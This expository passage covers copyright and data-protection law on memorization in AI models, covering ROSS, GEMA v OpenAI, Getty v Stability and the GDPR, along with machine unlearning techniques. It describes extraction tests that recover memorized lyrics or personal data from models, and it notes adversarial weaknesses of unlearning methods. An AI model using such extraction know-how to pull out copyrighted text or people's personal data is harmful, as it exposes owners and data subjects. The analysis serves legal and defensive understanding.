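ROSS Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each containing a question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes.

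One headnote summarizes the definition of originality in *Feist*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware set the texts side by side. The headnote reads "the work was independently created and has some minimal degree of creativity", and the training memo turned the same words into a question. The Supreme Court's sentence is longer and slightly different, and requires that the work "possesses at least some minimal degree of creativity".

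An expert for ROSS had identified 2,830 headnotes for which the matching memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed considerably from the opinion. The trial judge compared all three texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt ROSS had copied 2,243 headnotes. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz quotes his remark about a memo question that looks "more like a headnote than it does like the underlying judicial opinion". His method resembles the way Morris and colleagues count memorized bits, because both count a match only if a reference, in his case the opinion, cannot explain it.

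The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed that the 2,243 headnotes were original. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court found the originality in the editors' decisions about which points of law mattered and how to phrase them. The points of law themselves remain free for anyone to use. The court did not decide whether copyright would protect a headnote that repeats an opinion word for word, because none of the 2,243 did.

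Critics think merger should have prevented this result. The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) argued that the doctrine bars copyright in individual headnotes, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court got merger wrong. The objection is somewhat persuasive for the headnote on originality, because an editor can accurately define originality in one sentence in only a few ways, and Westlaw's guidelines tell editors to generally follow the court's language. The objection is weaker for a headnote that condenses several pages, since two good editors might write quite different summaries.

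ROSS also relied on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. ROSS's customers never saw a headnote, but the court considered the copying's ultimate purpose. Because both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law, the court called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS also meant its product to replace Westlaw. According to Brinsa, the court noted that ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million freely available opinions.

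An extraction test on ROSS's search engine would have found no headnotes, because the engine could return only passages from opinions. All the infringing copies were made before any customer used the engine. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, stressed that ROSS's AI was not generative, since it created no new expression. Unlike ROSS's engine, a generative model can output protected expression, which could help the copyright owner's case. But people can also use it to write new works that serve a different purpose from the originals, which could help the developer's.

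Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect pending AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately. ROSS has asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider the decision.

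### Near access-freeness

Developers would like a guarantee in advance that a model's outputs do not infringe. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, based one on the access requirement. A model that never had access to a work C cannot infringe the copyright in C, however similar its output, so they compare the real model p with a "safe" model trained without C. For a prompt x, p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C and every possible output y,

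p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

If k is small, the real model is never much more likely than the safe one to output a copy of C. A looser version limits the average difference instead of the difference for every output. This definition limits only the outputs, whereas differential privacy limits how much a record can affect the whole trained model.

Vyas and colleagues also describe how to build such a model. The developer splits the data in half, with each protected work in only one half, and trains one model on each. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1.

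Suppose that one model was trained without "The Tide Clerk" and, when prompted with the story's opening line, gives the next hundred words a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The other model has memorized the story. Given the same prompt, it returns those hundred words 90% of the time and otherwise behaves like the first model. The lower of the two models' probabilities for each possible continuation add up to about 0.1, so rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies each by about ten. The combined model therefore returns the passage with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁹, and k is log₂ 10, or about 3.3.

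This method fails if protected expression appears in both halves of the training data. Mario appears in so many pictures that both models would learn to draw him, and so would the combined model. The definition can then permit outputs that the law forbids.

It can also rule out outputs that the law allows. If only one newspaper article reports a fact, only one of the two models will be trained on that article, and the combined model will almost never output the fact, even though copyright law lets anyone repeat it.

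### An objection from the purpose of copyright

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran, who also co-wrote *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object to this approach in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023). Differential privacy and near access-freeness both limit the influence of individual items in the training data. That suits privacy, where the aim is to reveal as little as possible about each person. But copyright is meant to encourage people to learn from existing works and build on them, as long as they don't take protected expression without permission. For example, an author influenced by a novel is free to use its ideas.

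The law sometimes allows copying protected expression in full. Authors Alliance cites a case about a cultural history book that reproduced whole Grateful Dead concert posters. The court found fair use because the book presented the posters as historical artifacts. Comparing probabilities cannot reveal that such copying is allowed, because the ruling depended on how the publisher used the posters.

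Elkin-Koren and colleagues warn that the law would become stricter than intended if courts adopted such a limit as their standard for infringement. This is a good argument against treating every model that fails the definition as infringing. It is weaker against Vyas and colleagues, who offered near access-freeness as sufficient for protection. A developer could follow the definition as a precaution if it accepted losing facts and lawful quotations.

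### The clean room

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) showed that near access-freeness isn't sufficient either, because a model can satisfy it and still let a user copy a work word for word. One weakness is that the limit applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a user asks for a story one word at a time, and a safe model would give each correct word a probability of 5%. With a k of 4.4, the real model's probability can be up to 21 times as high, so it can return the right word every time. A hundred prompts can then yield a hundred words of the story, even though one prompt for the whole passage would almost certainly fail.

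Cohen's alternative is named after the software industry's "clean room", in which engineers who have never seen a competitor's code write their own version, much as Altai's eight programmers did. For each protected work, Cohen imagines a model trained on the same data without that work or anything derived from it. A user is blameless if their chance of producing something substantially similar to the work with this imagined model would be at most β, a small number. The training method gives clean-room protection if every blameless user's chance of doing so with the real model is at most κ, also a small number.

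A user who pastes "The Tide Clerk" into the prompt and asks for a copy would get one even from the clean-room model. That user is not blameless, so the definition guarantees no protection. Similarly, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues got no evidence of memorization by pasting Wikipedia passages into their prompts, because a model can copy text from its prompt without having memorized it. A user who only asks for a story about a clerk in a harbor is blameless, and the protection covers the whole conversation rather than each prompt separately.

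Cohen proved that differentially private training gives this protection if the data set is "golden", meaning that it contains at most one item derived from each protected work. For a single work, the definition of differential privacy gives

κ = e^ε × β + δ.

At ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a one-in-a-million chance of copying in the clean room becomes at most about seven in a million. Google's guarantee for VaultGemma has ε = 2, but it applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a whole work. If a story fills four sequences, ε rises to 8 and the limit to about 0.3%. For a novel that fills a hundred, the guarantee gives no useful limit. Web data is also far from golden, because fans and reviewers have quoted, summarized and extended popular books many thousands of times.

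Even a model that meets Cohen's definition can be involved in infringement. A blameless user may get a copy by bad luck, and US law can hold people liable for copying they didn't know about. The definition also ignores copies made during development, so ROSS's search engine would satisfy it with respect to the headnotes, because the engine could output only public court opinions. Conversely, the definition doesn't protect someone who types in a song to write a parody of it, although the parody may be fair use.

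Unlike near access-freeness, Cohen's definition restricts only outputs that are substantially similar to a protected work, and he leaves that judgment to the law. The definition therefore allows a model to repeat a fact that appeared in a single newspaper article. But the differentially private training that Cohen proved sufficient to meet the definition would probably keep the model from learning that fact.

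## Deciding whether a trained model contains a copy or personal data

Near access-freeness and Cohen's clean-room definition both limit what a model is likely to output. But copyright law may also apply to the trained model itself. If the weights contain a copy of a song's lyrics, the developer made that copy before anyone typed a prompt, and every company that downloads the weights makes another. Filtering the lyrics out of the model's responses would leave these copies in place. Data protection law may similarly apply if the weights contain Susan's phone number, because a company that stores personal data has duties toward the people concerned even if it never shows the data to anyone.

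### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled mostly in GEMA's favor on 11 November 2025. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

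GEMA's lawyers used plain prompts, asking for a song's lyrics by title, or for the chorus and then the first and second verses. Some chats used customized versions of the chatbot whose instructions called it an expert who knows all lyrics and can reproduce them correctly. The chatbot returned the lyrics with some changes. It did not search the web in any of these chats, so the words must have come from the model.

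The court concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics because the outputs matched the originals, and it considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It did not require a matched comparison, in which the lawyers would also have prompted the models for the lyrics of songs released after training. Such controls matter most when the prompt reveals part of the text or the text is easy to predict. The evidence was strong without them because the prompts contained little more than a song title.

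German law treats a work as reproduced when someone fixes it in a physical form that can make it perceptible, directly or indirectly. The court held that memorization meets both conditions, since the weights exist physically on a server and a prompt makes the lyrics readable. It regarded the lyrics as fixed even though training had broken them up into parameters, and GEMA did not have to identify which weights hold which song.

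Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the tokens of the memorized text had probabilities "often close to 100%". The small errors in the outputs are compatible with this, since a model that draws tokens at random, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, returns 200 tokens without an error only about 13% of the time. GEMA argued that this randomness isn't part of the model, because the model always calculates the same probabilities for the same prompt and the random draw takes place in a separate step that OpenAI designed.

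The court prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and held it liable for damages. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the outputs, because such simple prompts had not provoked them. The court rejected only GEMA's claim that the wrong words in the outputs violated the songwriters' personality rights, because it did not consider the errors serious enough.

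### Memorization and the mining exception

An EU directive lets people copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved that right. The directive defines mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. OpenAI argued that this exception covered training its models.

The court assessed the stages of the process separately. The exception covers a developer who copies web pages to assemble training data, because that copying prepares for an analysis. It does not cover memorization, which leaves the work itself in the finished model, where it no longer serves any analysis. The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy. According to PwC's *LG München*, it reasoned that the exception gives authors no payment because mining is supposed to extract only information and leave their income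 from the work unharmed, whereas a model that keeps the work does harm that income. The court added that the owners should not have to bear the risk of memorization, because it comes entirely from the developer's side.

On this reasoning, a developer may train a model on a lyric to learn how songs rhyme, as long as the model does not memorize the lyric. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) therefore rejects the common reading that the judgment puts AI training outside the exception altogether. This condition is hard to meet, because a developer cannot know before training exactly which texts a model will memorize, and Feldman's argument about rare examples suggests that an accurate model has to memorize some texts. The condition is easier to meet for famous lyrics, because removing duplicates from the training data greatly reduces the memorization of widely copied texts.

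Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court treats the possibility of reconstructing a work as a reproduction, even if the model contains no physical copy. He thinks this undermines the purpose of the mining exception. The objection is not very convincing for these nine songs, since they could be reconstructed with a few ordinary questions. It is stronger for text that would take an enormous number of attempts to extract, because the judgment's headnotes set no limit on how difficult the reconstruction may be.

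### A London case without stored copies

A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion do not store copies of Getty's photographs. The two courts considered different claims and evidence, so their decisions are not as opposed as they appear.

Getty originally claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by training on its photographs and by generating similar pictures. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that by trial Getty had accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK and had abandoned both claims. Getty kept a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns people who import or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy".

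Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed copyright, as Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) explains. Getty did not argue that the weights contained its photographs. By similar reasoning, an index compiled from pirated photocopies could be an infringing copy of the books, although it contains none of their text.

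In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, as model weights are, but held that an infringing copy must be a copy. Stability had copied photographs while training the model, but on the evidence at trial, the weights "never contained or stored" infringing copies of Getty's works (Adde, 2026).

That finding does not rule out that Stable Diffusion memorized some images. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a version of it returned a recognizable training photograph of Ann Graham Lotz when given only her name. Getty could have tried to show the same for particular photographs of its own, but did not make this part of its case. GEMA had outputs that matched nine works, and nobody disputed that those works were in the training data. Location also helped GEMA, because OpenAI ran its models on servers in Europe, including some in Germany.

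### The appeals and GEMA's case against Suno

Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge said the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software in general (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins with its original argument, the weights could be an infringing copy without containing any photographs, so the appeal court might not have to consider memorization. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that even then the ruling would presumably cover only the downloadable version of the model. Stability hosts the web version on servers outside the UK, so it does not import that version's weights.

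OpenAI filed its own appeal in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court. MME expects that the case could eventually reach the EU's Court of Justice. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still described the ruling as under appeal in August 2026.

By then GEMA had won a second case, against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. The Munich court ruled on 31 July 2026 on six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Neither side disputed that the songs were in the training data. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that Suno's model reproduced the songs in response to relatively simple prompts, and that the court again refused to apply the mining exception.

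An audio model discards some detail by design, so the court had to decide how exact a memorized copy must be. Conventus Law explains that the court no longer required the model to have kept a complete work, as it had found in the case about OpenAI and song lyrics. The weights only had to contain at least part of the content itself, in addition to the usual patterns and correlations. The court considered what the model had kept from a song rather than how much. This brings the test for a copy in the weights closer to the substantial similarity test that courts apply to outputs.

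Suno replied that its model was too small to store the training data. This did not persuade the court, because GEMA claimed only that the model had kept six works. The capacity estimate by Morris and colleagues supports the court's reasoning, since a model that cannot hold most of its training data still has ample room for a few works. The court also relied on research that links memorization to how often a work appears in the training data.

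The judgment against Suno was not final when GEMA's lawyers, RAUE (2026), announced it. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports that the court found violations of German law and, because Suno had trained its model in the United States, of US law as well. A German court's view of US law does not bind American courts.

### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v. Google

Another case, already before the Court of Justice, is its first on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot. Its main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini's summary added a 25-meter pool that the article had never mentioned. Like Company relies on a right related to copyright that protects press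 publishers against the online use of their publications. It does not claim copyright in its articles.

An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a decision to the Court. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), dated 3 November 2026, puts its whole discussion of training under the heading "the hypothetical part". Maciej Szpunar advises the judges to reject the two questions about training as inadmissible. He finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he does not regard training as an online use of a press publication. He still discusses the issues to assist the Court, but warns that some of his views on them are provisional.

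This hypothetical part has a subsection on the trained model, within a longer passage headed by the proposition that using protected works for training "involves acts of reproduction". That proposition covers the whole process, including the copying that precedes training, so it does not mean that every finished model is a copy of everything in its training data. Szpunar then turns to the mining exception and concludes, according to the summary in CJEU's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), that it generally permits training on protected works.

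Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes two limits on this permission. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources or get around technical barriers, and they must respect an owner's machine-readable objection. Neither limit concerns memorization, so a developer could obtain a song lawfully, with no objection from its owner, and still produce a model that reproduces it.

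Szpunar's view is more favorable to developers than the Munich court's, but the two are compatible in most cases because the Munich court also allows training that does not lead to memorization. They could conflict over works like GEMA's nine songs, where the judges would have to decide whether the general permission to train covers a lyric that remains in the finished model. They probably won't have to decide that in Like Company's case, because the questions Szpunar considers relevant concern articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering. That text comes from the publisher's site and need not be in the weights.

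The opinion does not bind the Court, which has started its deliberations and will give judgment later.

### What the prompt contributes and what the model contributes

US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper report more than a hundred pending US lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, most of which challenge the copying of works for training. Some plaintiffs argued that a model is a derivative work simply because the developer trained it on their books or pictures, and courts generally rejected this argument.

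The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model fits this definition for any work it has memorized. Developers often reply that a model contains only statistical patterns, but patterns specific enough for the model to return a near-exact copy of a novel also contain the novel's expression. Similarly, a compressed music file is a copy of the song even though people can't understand the numbers in it.

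Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the Munich court misunderstood how machine learning works and wrongly labeled memorization as reproduction. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* examines whether EU law should classify memorization as reproduction when a model's weights encode a work only probabilistically and in a form people cannot perceive.

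Haviv and colleagues argue that extraction does not prove that the model contains a copy, because it relies on prior knowledge of the work. The standard test takes its prompts from the book itself, so someone without the book could not use the test to read it.

A rough count of bits shows when this objection is strongest. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each prompt token carries at most about 17 bits, so a ten-token question that names a song carries at most 170 bits. A 300-token song takes about 900 bits to encode, at about 3 bits per token, for someone who knows the language but not the song. If the model returns the song correctly at the first attempt, at least 730 of those bits must have come from the weights. In the standard test, the 50-token prefix can carry up to 850 bits and the 50-token suffix takes only about 150 to encode, so the count doesn't show where the suffix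 came from. The researcher needs the thresholds from a matched comparison to show that the suffix came from training and could not have been guessed from the prefix.

Prior knowledge is therefore a good reason not to treat every 50-token match as proof of a copy. But it does not refute GEMA's evidence, or the evidence from Llama 3.1 70B, which generated a nearly complete *Harry Potter* with very little help. Haviv and colleagues could accept this evidence and still argue that stored information is not automatically a copy in the legal sense.

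### A test based on ease of extraction

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Cooper also co-wrote *The Files are in the Computer*, which puts more weight on what the model has memorized. Lemley has represented AI developers, including Meta, in copyright cases, though he had no clients by July 2026.

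On this approach, the weights of Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, of which the sliding-window test extracted less than 1%. Kadrey was the lead plaintiff in a case against Meta that a California court decided in June 2025. The plaintiffs' expert could not get any Llama model to generate more than fifty words and punctuation marks from their books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the court used this evidence only to assess harm to the market for the books and did not consider whether the weights were copies.

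According to the matched comparison, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized about 31% of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. Most of that text is in passages that random attempts would practically never produce. A judge who follows Cooper and Grimmelmann might find that the weights contain a copy of those passages, but Lemley and Cooper's prediction implies that a judge probably would not.

A test based on how easily a model produces the text lets owners prove their case with ordinary prompts, as GEMA did, and protects developers from liability for text no user will ever see. Its main drawback is that the result depends on the available methods. Beam search already recovers some passages that 100,000 random attempts would miss. If someone publishes a better method, a model could become a copy of a book years after its release, even though its weights haven't changed. Safeguards also complicate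 the test, because a company may block a book in its chatbot but publish the weights, which anyone can run without the block. A court would then have to decide whose attempts count.

### Personal data in the weights

A similar question under European data protection law is whether a model's weights contain personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person and not to anonymous information. To decide whether someone is identifiable, authorities consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including the cost and time required. If the weights contain personal data, a company that stores the model needs a legal basis for doing so, and people can ask to see their data or have it erased. These duties do not apply to the weights of an anonymous model.

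Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and converts them into numerical relationships, and in the authority's view these fragments no longer refer to a particular person. It accepted that researchers had extracted training data from some models, but thought such attacks usually take too much effort to count as reasonably likely. On this view, Susan could demand that a company stop its chatbot from giving out her number, but could not demand anything about the model's weights. A company could also lawfully use a model that its developer had trained unlawfully.

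The part of this argument about tokens is weak, because a computer also stores an address book as numbers that mean nothing until software decodes them, and the address book is clearly personal data. If a model gives Susan's number far more readily than the general pattern of phone numbers would explain, the weights contain information about her, in whatever form. The authority's point about effort is better, because the legal test depends on what people are reasonably likely to do. But the effort required has to be checked for each model, and a single prompt is enough to extract some memorized contact details.

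In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024. Ireland's authority had asked for it. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not anonymous in every case, and that authorities have to assess each model individually. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

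- the likelihood that someone can extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant;
- the likelihood that someone obtains such data through prompts, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant too.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the data, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. A low average risk is therefore not enough. If a developer trains a model on the details of 100 million people and the model reveals the details of one in every million, 100 people are exposed and the model isn't anonymous.

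The Board expects developers to document how they selected and cleaned the data, whether they used methods such as differential privacy, and how the model withstood known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it repeat its training data. An authority that cannot confirm anonymity from these documents may conclude that the developer has failed to account for its data processing. A differential privacy guarantee would be useful evidence, but a guarantee like VaultGemma's protects single sequences of text, while the Board's conditions concern people.

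Regulators elsewhere have also accepted that a model can contain personal data. Under a California law signed in September 2024, personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. In July 2025 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, advised developers to attack their own models and record the results. It also said that a system built around a non-anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR if its safeguards make it very unlikely that anyone can extract personal data. Such safeguards can therefore change the legal status of using the model, although they could not do so under the Munich court's reasoning about copies.

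Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names removed may be personal data for the organization that holds the key, but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. By the same logic, a model might contain personal data for a developer who can inspect its weights and training data, but not for a customer who can only send it filtered prompts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject the change because it would narrow the protection.

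### Comparing the two thresholds

Under both bodies of law, whether a model contains a copy or personal data depends on what people can extract from it, but the laws differ on what counts and how hard it may be to extract. The table applies them to four cases.

| What someone can get from the model | Does the model contain a copy? | Does it contain personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics, by asking for the title | Yes, according to the Munich court | Usually not |
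| A passage from a novel, after 10²¹ attempts | Unclear in Munich; probably not on Lemley and Cooper's prediction | No, if it concerns invented people |
| Susan's phone number, after a few hundred attempts | No, because the number is a fact | Yes |
| Only that a patient's record was in the training data | No | Possibly, by the Board's conditions |

Data protection law sets no minimum length, so ten digits are enough, whereas a copy under copyright law must include some original expression. Data protection law also counts extraction methods that take more effort. A journalist or a stalker might well send several hundred prompts to find a phone number, and the Board's conditions take such people into account. The Munich court did not need to consider such persistent users because a few questions had produced the lyrics.

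Someone testing for a copy can compare the output with the book, but a stranger looking for personal data, such as Susan's number, doesn't know which output is correct. If the model returns the right number 1% of the time and otherwise invents one, 300 attempts will produce the right number about three times. If the invented numbers are spread evenly, they will rarely repeat, so the stranger can pick out Susan's because it does. If the model returns one wrong number more often than Susan's, the stranger will probably pick that one, and Susan's number is safer than its 1% probability suggests.

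Copyright and data protection law also treat errors differently. The more words a chatbot changes in a lyric, the less likely the output is to be a copy. A false statement about a real person is still personal data under the GDPR, which gives people a right to have it corrected. But a false statement in an output doesn't show that the weights contain data about that person from training, because a model can generate one about a name that wasn't in its training data.

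The law also assigns the burden of proof differently. GEMA had to prove its case song by song, and it won on nine lyrics out of everything in OpenAI's training data. A developer who wants to treat a model as anonymous has to show an authority that the risk is insignificant for everyone in the data. Extraction tests can help a songwriter more easily than that developer, because one successful prompt is good evidence that a model has memorized a lyric, but a million failed prompts don't rule out that another would reveal somebody's address.

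## What an unlearning claim means under each test

A developer whose model contains a copied lyric or somebody's phone number could delete the model and train another without the pages that contained it. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to repair the existing model. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning up to early December 2024, more than half of them from that year. The methods in these papers aim at different results, so a model can meet one field's standard for unlearning without meeting another's.

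### Comparing the result with a retrained model

The strictest definition uses a retrained model as its reference. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, the part of D that the developer wants to remove. Unlearning is exact if

Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same probability distribution as Train(D without F).

Exact unlearning requires that any particular set of weights be as likely to come from the unlearning procedure as from retraining without the deleted data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that models trained on the same data can have different weights, and that different data sets can lead to the same weights. Evidence of exact unlearning therefore has to come from how the developer produced the model, because inspecting the finished model can't confirm it.

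Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. In a common version, for every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. Suppose S contains all models that give Susan's number with a probability of at least 1%, and one retraining run in a thousand produces such a model. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, unlearning may produce one at most 2.7 times in a thousand.

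The inequality comes from differential privacy. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model trained with differential privacy already meets the approximate standard for any single record, so the developer can leave it unchanged. Bourtoule and colleagues apply a stricter tolerance. They don't accept differential privacy as a substitute for forgetting, because every record still contributes a little to the model and they want that contribution to be zero.

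Many papers on unlearning describe output suppression, which makes certain responses less likely, and never compare the result with a retrained model. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for claims about matching a retrained model, and to call everything else by what it does, such as suppression, editing or refusal. They accept that retraining a leading model is usually not feasible. In that case, a researcher can compare the result with a substitute, such as a version of the model saved before the forget set entered training, and should say what the substitute leaves out.

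Triantafillou and colleagues describe another confusion, between two goals a developer might have when asking for a model that has forgotten a hundred papers on a hazardous technique. They call it "untraining" if the goal is to match a model trained without those papers. The model may still know the technique from the remaining texts. They call it "unlearning" if the papers are only samples and the goal is to match a model trained without any text on the technique. They admit that nobody may be able to list every text on a subject, and that a very general skill may have no natural set of texts to leave out.

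### Retraining one shard

Bourtoule and colleagues achieve exact unlearning without retraining everything. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), has four steps:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Add the shard's data in slices, and save the weights before each new slice.
3. To answer a question, combine the answers of all the models, for example by majority vote.
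4. To remove a record, delete it from its shard, go back to the weights saved before its slice, and retrain that one model from there.

They tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a data set of shopping records, removing eight records was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch. Eight random records fall into about seven of the 20 shards, so retraining only those shards gives a speed-up of about three, and the saved slices explain most of the rest. Removing 18 records from a set of house-number pictures was only 2.45 times as fast as retraining. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

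The method did worse on ImageNet, a harder collection of pictures. Removing 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had learned from a small part of the data. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA cannot then remove any of the pictures that model was trained on. Bogen and colleagues add that developers have to plan for such methods before training. Nobody can apply them to a finished model like Llama 3 405B, and they are very expensive for models of that size.

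### Raising the error on unwanted text

Gradient-based forgetting works on any finished model whose weights the developer can change. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that makes a text more probable, and gradient ascent moves them the opposite way. Used alone, it soon damages the rest of the model, so developers usually add a second term. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the combined loss as

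loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on text to retain).

Training reduces this total, which raises the model's error on the forget set while limiting damage elsewhere. With a larger α, the model preserves more of its performance on the retained text but forgets less.

Gradient ascent can push a model's error on the removed text far above that of a retrained model, which would predict that text about as well as any other unseen text. The formula doesn't refer to a retrained model, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

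A model can also unlearn the wording of a sentence without unlearning its content. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss an experiment with gradient ascent and a related method, negative preference optimization. The models no longer produced the sentences that researchers had targeted, but they still produced paraphrases with the same content, because lowering the probability of one wording had raised the probability of others.

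### Scrambling the model's internal signals

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes how a model processes a text internally. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, it does not directly reduce the probability of particular words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers that it passes on to the next layer. Let M(t) be that list in one layer of the changed model and M₀(t) the same list in the original. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), RMU trains the model to reduce

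average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the forget text + α × average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the retained text.

Here u is a random direction, c sets the strength of the effect, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. The first term pulls the signals for hazardous text toward one meaningless list, which leaves little useful information for later layers. The second term keeps the signals for other text close to the original.

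Li and colleagues also describe a version called CUT, which replaces the random direction with the difference between the signals for "You are a novice at [subject]" and "You are an expert at [subject]". CUT reduced a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and a 34-billion-weight model's from 76.3% to 30.9%. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 and 3.9 points, but scores in introductory virology and computer security fell much more.

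A score so close to the 25% expected from random guessing doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks knowledge of the subject, since a model without that knowledge could still score higher by choosing the longest answer. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that RMU is very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the method distorts the signals for all the tokens that follow, so the low scores may partly reflect a model that can no longer process the question properly.

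### What deletion and suppression leave in the model

Bogen and colleagues argue that neither removal nor suppression can replace the other. Deleting observed information from the training data leaves latent information, which the model can derive from other texts. Choosing what to delete is also difficult. To stop an image generator from drawing Spiderman, a developer could remove every licensed picture of him but miss pictures of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything about spiders, comic books and the colors red and blue might work but would remove far more than intended.

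Suppression has the opposite weakness, because it may leave the information in the weights. The company may even have to keep Susan's number so that a filter can recognize and block it.

The argument is strongest for single facts and familiar characters, because they appear in many places. It is weaker for a specialized subject when a developer can find most of the texts about it, as O'Brien and colleagues did for hazardous biology.

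### Privacy after a deletion request

If people withdraw permission to use their records, privacy researchers want the model to be equivalent to one never trained on those records. Exact methods achieve this by design if the developer has found the right records. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures with the person in the background. The forget set for Susan's number has to include every page that gives it.

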